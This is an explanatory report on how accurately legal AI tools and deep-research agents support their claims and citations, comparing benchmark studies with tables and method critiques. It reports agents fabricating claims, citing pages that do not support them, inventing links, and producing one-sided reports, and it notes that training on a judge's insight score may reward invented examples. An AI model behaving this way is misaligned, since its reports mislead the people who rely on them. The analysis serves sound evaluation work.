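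The legal tools also had lower hallucination rates partly because they gave fewer complete answers. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on 17% of questions and gave accurate, properly cited answers to only 20%. The rest of its answers were incomplete, so nearly half of its complete answers contained a hallucination. When Magesh and colleagues counted only direct responses, neither Thomson Reuters tool was significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4. Lexis+ AI still had a lower hallucination rate than both Thomson Reuters tools, but the study did not test a version of Lexis+ AI without search, so it cannot show how much of this advantage came from reading sources.

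## Research agents that read many sources and write reports

A *research agent*, which companies often sell as "deep research", does more than search products such as AI Overviews. It plans what to look for, reads, takes notes, searches again for what is missing, and then writes a report from what it found. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) defines such an agent by three actions: searching (which returns titles, addresses and short extracts), fetching a page's text, and stopping. A single report can cite more than a hundred web pages.

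### One open system, step by step

Companies rarely publish how their agents work. Yamada, Ikeda and colleagues (2025), in *An Open and Reproducible Deep Research Agent for Long-Form Question Answering*, describe a competition-winning system whose parts are open. It works like this:

1. A search engine looks up the user's question in a collection of two billion web pages and returns 100 of them.
2. A small language model, the reranker, judges how well each page fits the query, and the system keeps the best ten.
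3. A larger model, the summariser, writes notes on the ten pages. After each fact it puts the code of the page it came from, such as "#ab12".
4. The agent, a fine-tuned copy of the same large model, reads the question and the notes. If it needs more, it writes a new query and the system repeats the first three steps, up to five times.
5. The agent writes the answer, using the page codes as citations.

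The agent sees only the notes, not the pages, so its answer can match the notes perfectly and still misreport a page. If each rewriting, from page to notes and from notes to answer, preserved 95% of claims, only about 90% would still match the page.

Suppose someone asks how adult moon jellyfish find food without a brain. An unsupported claim can enter at any step:

| Step | What can go wrong | Example |
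|---|---|---|
| Writing the query | It drops a condition | Without "adult", the results describe the young stage, which lives attached to rocks. |
| Keeping ten pages | The reranker discards the right one | The agent fills the gap from model memory. |
| Taking notes | A qualifier disappears | "Box jellyfish have 24 eyes" becomes "jellyfish have 24 eyes". |
| Searching again | The new query assumes the error | The agent looks up what moon jellyfish do with their 24 eyes. |
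| Writing the answer | The agent merges two notes | Moon jellyfish now hunt by sight, with two citations. |

From the second search on, the summariser also receives the agent's earlier reasoning and is told to combine it with the new extracts. A guess in that reasoning could end up in the notes beside a page code.

The system's training does little to prevent any of this. Yamada and colleagues had the agent answer 1,000 questions 20 times each, and OpenAI's o3-mini scored the answers for clarity and insight. For half of the questions, o3-mini also checked how many key points the answer covered, taken from pages that search users had clicked on. The agent then learned to prefer the highest-scoring answer to each question over the lowest-scoring one. These are the results on 100 new questions:

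| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity, out of 10 | 6.71 | 8.18 |
| Insight, out of 10 | 6.52 | 7.50 |
| Key points covered | 43.4% | 44.3% |
| Searches per answer | 1.03 | 1.20 |
| Answers with wrongly formatted citations | 6% | 9% |

Yamada and colleagues call the third measure "factuality", but it measures coverage, so an invented claim doesn't lower the score. The insight score may even encourage invention. The scoring instructions call for specific real-world examples, including who did what and how it turned out, but o3-mini receives only the question and the answer. Unless o3-mini can recognize a made-up example from its own knowledge, that example scores as well as a real one. Training clearly made the answers easier to read, but nobody measured whether it made them better supported.

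### Auditing the steps as well as the report

*Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) examines the plans, searches and summaries that six agents display while they work. Its pipeline splits this record into individual claims and planned steps, and splits the user's question into separate conditions. It first checks each claim in a report against the documents cited for it. If they do not support the claim, it checks everything else the agent retrieved. It labels the claim *misattributed* if it finds support there and *fabricated* if it does not.

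| Agent | Claims fabricated | Claims misattributed | User's conditions neglected | Planned steps built on an earlier error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 11.0% | 11.0% | 18.8% | 1.1% |
| OpenAI | 14.6% | 7.5% | 4.2% | 0.6% |
| Perplexity | 9.8% | 12.2% | 18.4% | 0.2% |
| Qwen | 11.5% | 11.4% | 10.5% | 1.8% |
| Grok | 15.1% | 12.6% | Not visible | Not visible |
| Salesforce | 10.6% | 21.4% | 28.5% | 0.9% |

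For the first four agents, the two kinds of faulty claim add up to 22% or 23%. These rates include claims in interim summaries that may never have appeared in the report. The test was also deliberately hard. Zhan and colleagues chose 75 of the 100 questions because two other agents had made the most errors on them.

The researchers altered the other 25 questions, for example by changing a date, so that they had no answer. Gemini recognised none of these as unanswerable, even though a question counted as correct if either of two attempts was right. Salesforce's agent recognised 20 and Qwen's 18, but neither correctly answered any of 25 similar questions that did have answers. OpenAI's agent recognised 7 of the unanswerable questions and correctly answered 7 of the answerable ones.

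Zhan and colleagues attribute much of the problem to early errors that spread. For Gemini and OpenAI, more than 57% of the errors that started a chain came in the first third of the work. But fewer than 2% of any agent's planned steps were based on an earlier error. The chains also include links between claims. An entailment model identified these links, and such a model would link an error to a simple repetition of it. Errors do spread, but these figures don't show that this is the main source of unsupported claims.

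The agents also used much less of what they found in later searches, even when those pages were more relevant. Zhan and colleagues report a second bias, towards facts that many passages repeat. Among the most relevant groups of similar passages, agents ignored 83.6% of the small groups and 74.4% of the large ones. The difference may be partly an artefact, because a group counted as used if the agent used any passage in it, and large groups have more passages.

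### DeepTRACE: which sources a report cites and which ones support it

In *DeepTRACE*, Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) audited answers from nine public search and research products in August 2025. They asked 303 questions, 168 on debated issues and 135 from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology. GPT-5 split each answer into statements and marked those that helped to answer the question. It then read every source the product had listed and judged whether that source supported each statement.

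This produces two tables with a row for each statement and a column for each source. One records what the answer cites and the other what the sources support. Here they are combined for a short answer about jellyfish:

| Statement | Source A | Source B | Source C |
|---|---|---|---|
| They have no brain. | Cited, supports | Supports | |
| Their nerve cells sense touch. | Supports | Cited | |
| They are about 95% water. | | Supports | Cited, supports |
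| Most live for a few hours. | Cited | | |

The main scores follow from counting cells:

- *Citation accuracy* is the share of citations whose source supports the statement. Two of the four do, so it is 50%.
- *Citation thoroughness* is the share of supporting links that the answer cites. It cites two of five, or 40%.
- *Unsupported statements* are relevant statements that no listed source supports. Only the last one qualifies, so the rate is 25%.
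- *Source necessity* is the smallest number of sources that would cover every supported statement, divided by the number listed. A and B are enough, so it is 2/3, or 67%.

Another score covers debated questions and counts an answer as one-sided if it gives arguments for only one side.

| Product and mode | Statements per answer | Relevant | Unsupported | Citation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, web search | 34.9 | 41.1% | 58.9% | 31.4% |
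| GPT-5, deep research | 141.6 | 87.5% | 12.5% | 79.1% |
| YouChat, deep research | 52.7 | 45.5% | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Perplexity, deep research | 30.1 | 22.5% | 97.5% | 58.0% |
| Copilot, Think Deeper | 36.7 | 13.2% | 90.2% | 62.1% |
| Gemini, deep research | 23.9 | 12.4% | 53.6% | 50.3% |

Venkit and colleagues summarise the research modes' citation accuracy as 40% to 80%. The lower end comes from the 40.3% reported for Gemini in their text, but their table lists 50.3%.

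GPT-5 provides the clearest comparison of a research mode with ordinary search from the same company. Its research mode cited sources far more accurately, at 79.1% compared with 31.4% for search. It also had a smaller share of unsupported statements, but this result is less certain. In both GPT-5 rows, the relevant and unsupported shares add up to exactly 100%, although they measure different things and do not add up this way for any other product. This may be a coincidence or a calculation error. If the figures are correct, a research report still contains more unsupported statements than a search answer, about 15 compared with 8, because it is four times as long.

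For You.com and Perplexity, by contrast, a larger share of statements was unsupported in research mode (74.6% and 97.5%, respectively) than in ordinary search (between 23% and 47%). Perplexity's 97.5% is hard to believe. Multiplying the averages gives about seven relevant statements per answer, of which about 0.2 had support, but also three or four accurate citations. Nearly all of those citations would have to be attached to irrelevant statements. So the audit does not establish whether research modes in general are better supported than ordinary search.

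GPT-5's judgements of support also correlated only moderately with human ones (0.62 on 100 checks). In the 2026 conference version, Venkit and colleagues add that they treat the results as descriptive and do not take the judge's verdicts as ground truth.

On debated questions, 54.7% of GPT-5's research reports and 94.8% of Copilot's were one-sided. GPT-5 argued for a ban on bottled water when asked why we should ban it, and against a ban when asked why we should not. The wording of the question influenced which evidence each report included, so a report could be one-sided even when its sources fully supported it.

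### Working links to pages that do not support the claim

In May 2026, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, separated three things that a good citation needs. The link has to open, the page has to be on the same topic as the claim, and the page has to support the claim's facts. They gave 14 models a web search tool and had them write reports on research questions. These are some of the results:

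| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

The links almost always open on a page about the right topic, but the page may not contain the claim. HalluHard found the same pattern with its research questions.

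Two features of the method probably make the last column too low. When several sentences come before a citation, the program attaches the citation to all of them, including any that the model did not mean to cite. The program also checks each source separately, and *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) points out that this can fail a claim that correctly combines several sources. The relevance judge read only the first 5,000 characters of each page. If the support judge did too, it would have rejected claims taken from further down, much as Cochran's judge did when a script cut its passages short.

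Dead and invented links are a smaller problem and easier to fix. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) counted a link as invented if it did not open and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy. By this test, 4.8% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's links were invented with ordinary search and 13.3% in research mode, where it gave about 113 links per question instead of 16. The rate for OpenAI's research agent was only 3.5%, so a long list of links does not have to contain many invented ones. When Rao and colleagues gave three models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, a tool for checking links, the share of dead links fell below 1% for all three.

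### Experts who miss errors in their own field

Checking whether a page supports a claim can take a specialist hours, and specialists often get it wrong. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level researchers to check AI-written reports. The researchers had proposed the questions for these reports, in fields where they had published. The claims they checked included 143 with known answers. Huang and colleagues had planted an error in 120 of these, such as a reversed cause and effect or a missing qualifier.

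The experts judged 60.8% of the 143 claims correctly. Calling every claim unsupported would have scored 84%. The experts got 56 claims wrong, and only 23 of the 143 were sound, so they must have missed at least 33 of the planted errors.

The experts did much better when they had an argument to assess. In a second round, an AI checker gave its verdict and evidence whenever it disagreed with the expert's label, and the expert decided which was right. The checker led the experts to correct 22.4% of the labels and misled them on 2.8%. After two more rounds with stronger checkers, the experts' accuracy reached 90.9%.

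In the final labels, 27.0% of the claims without planted errors were unsupported. Huang and colleagues selected important and risky claims, so the rate for whole reports is probably lower. They also judged support by the wider scientific literature, so a claim could be labeled unsupported even if its cited page supported it.

Automatic checkers designed for simpler text did badly on these reports. SAFE judged 55.9% of the claims correctly, while approving every claim would have been correct about 60% of the time. Its short search extracts often missed evidence spread across a paper, so it rejected most of the supported claims. Huang and colleagues built a checker that reads whole documents and asks follow-up questions, and with the same model, GPT-4.1, it judged 83.4% of the claims correctly. Its lead may be somewhat inflated, because versions of this checker had proposed some of the corrections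 to the labels. It also cost $1.16 per claim.

### Whether more searching helps

Each extra source gives an agent more to report, but also another chance to misread something or wrongly combine information from different sources. Suppose a short report makes 50 claims, 80% of them supported, and a longer one makes 200 claims, 60% of them supported. The longer report has 120 supported claims instead of 40, but also 80 unsupported claims instead of 10.

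Onweller and colleagues tested the effect on support by limiting how many times two models could use their tools. This is how often the cited page supported the claim:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Scores for links and relevance stayed above 92% throughout. Onweller and colleagues conclude that too much information makes models worse at reporting facts accurately. Support fell for both models, so the direction is credible, but the size of the fall is doubtful because they do not report how many citations they checked at each limit. The 78.6% and 80.0% figures could be as few as 11 out of 14 and 4 out of 5. In their main test, the leading models averaged at least 73 tool calls, and GPT-5.4 had 47.7% support, more than it had here with a limit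 of 10. The choice of questions may therefore matter as much as the number of searches. They also do not report how many supported claims each setting produced, so the longer searches may still have given readers more accurate information in total.

Other experiments found that extra retrieval barely changed accuracy. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) describes a test of two agents on 100 questions, each with a misleading hint. When each search returned 20 results instead of 5, the searches found 8.6 percentage points more of the pages needed for the answer. But the agents did not open a needed page more often, and their accuracy changed by only half a point. Huang and colleagues gave an existing research agent a larger search budget for checking claims. Its cost per claim rose from $0.18 to $0.28, while its accuracy went from 69.1% to 68.3%.

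Comparisons between different agents look more favourable to searching. Across 12 systems in *LifeSearch* (2026), those that took more steps generally scored higher, with a correlation of 0.76. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 86 steps and scored 63.4%, while GLM-5.2 averaged 11 and scored 37.1%. However, a better model may both search longer and write better reports. The score also rewards complete answers, so extra searching should help raise it even if the share of supported claims stays the same.

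*LiveResearchBench* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of the research process, because it tests GPT-5 both as a single model with web search and inside Open Deep Research, a system that divides the work among several agents.

| | GPT-5 with web search | Open Deep Research with GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Required points covered | 83.4% | 65.3% |
| Score for linking claims to sources, out of 100 | 69.0 | 77.2 |
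| Unsupported citations per report, broad information searches | 13.3 | 19.7 |
| Unsupported citations per report, market analysis | 43.8 | 68.4 |

The multi-agent system attached sources to more of its claims, so it had more citations that could be wrong. Wang and colleagues do not report the total number of citations, so its error rate could be higher or lower than GPT-5's. The system also covered fewer of the points users asked for. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the system losing evidence when it condenses hundreds of web pages, which can exceed what a model can take in at once.
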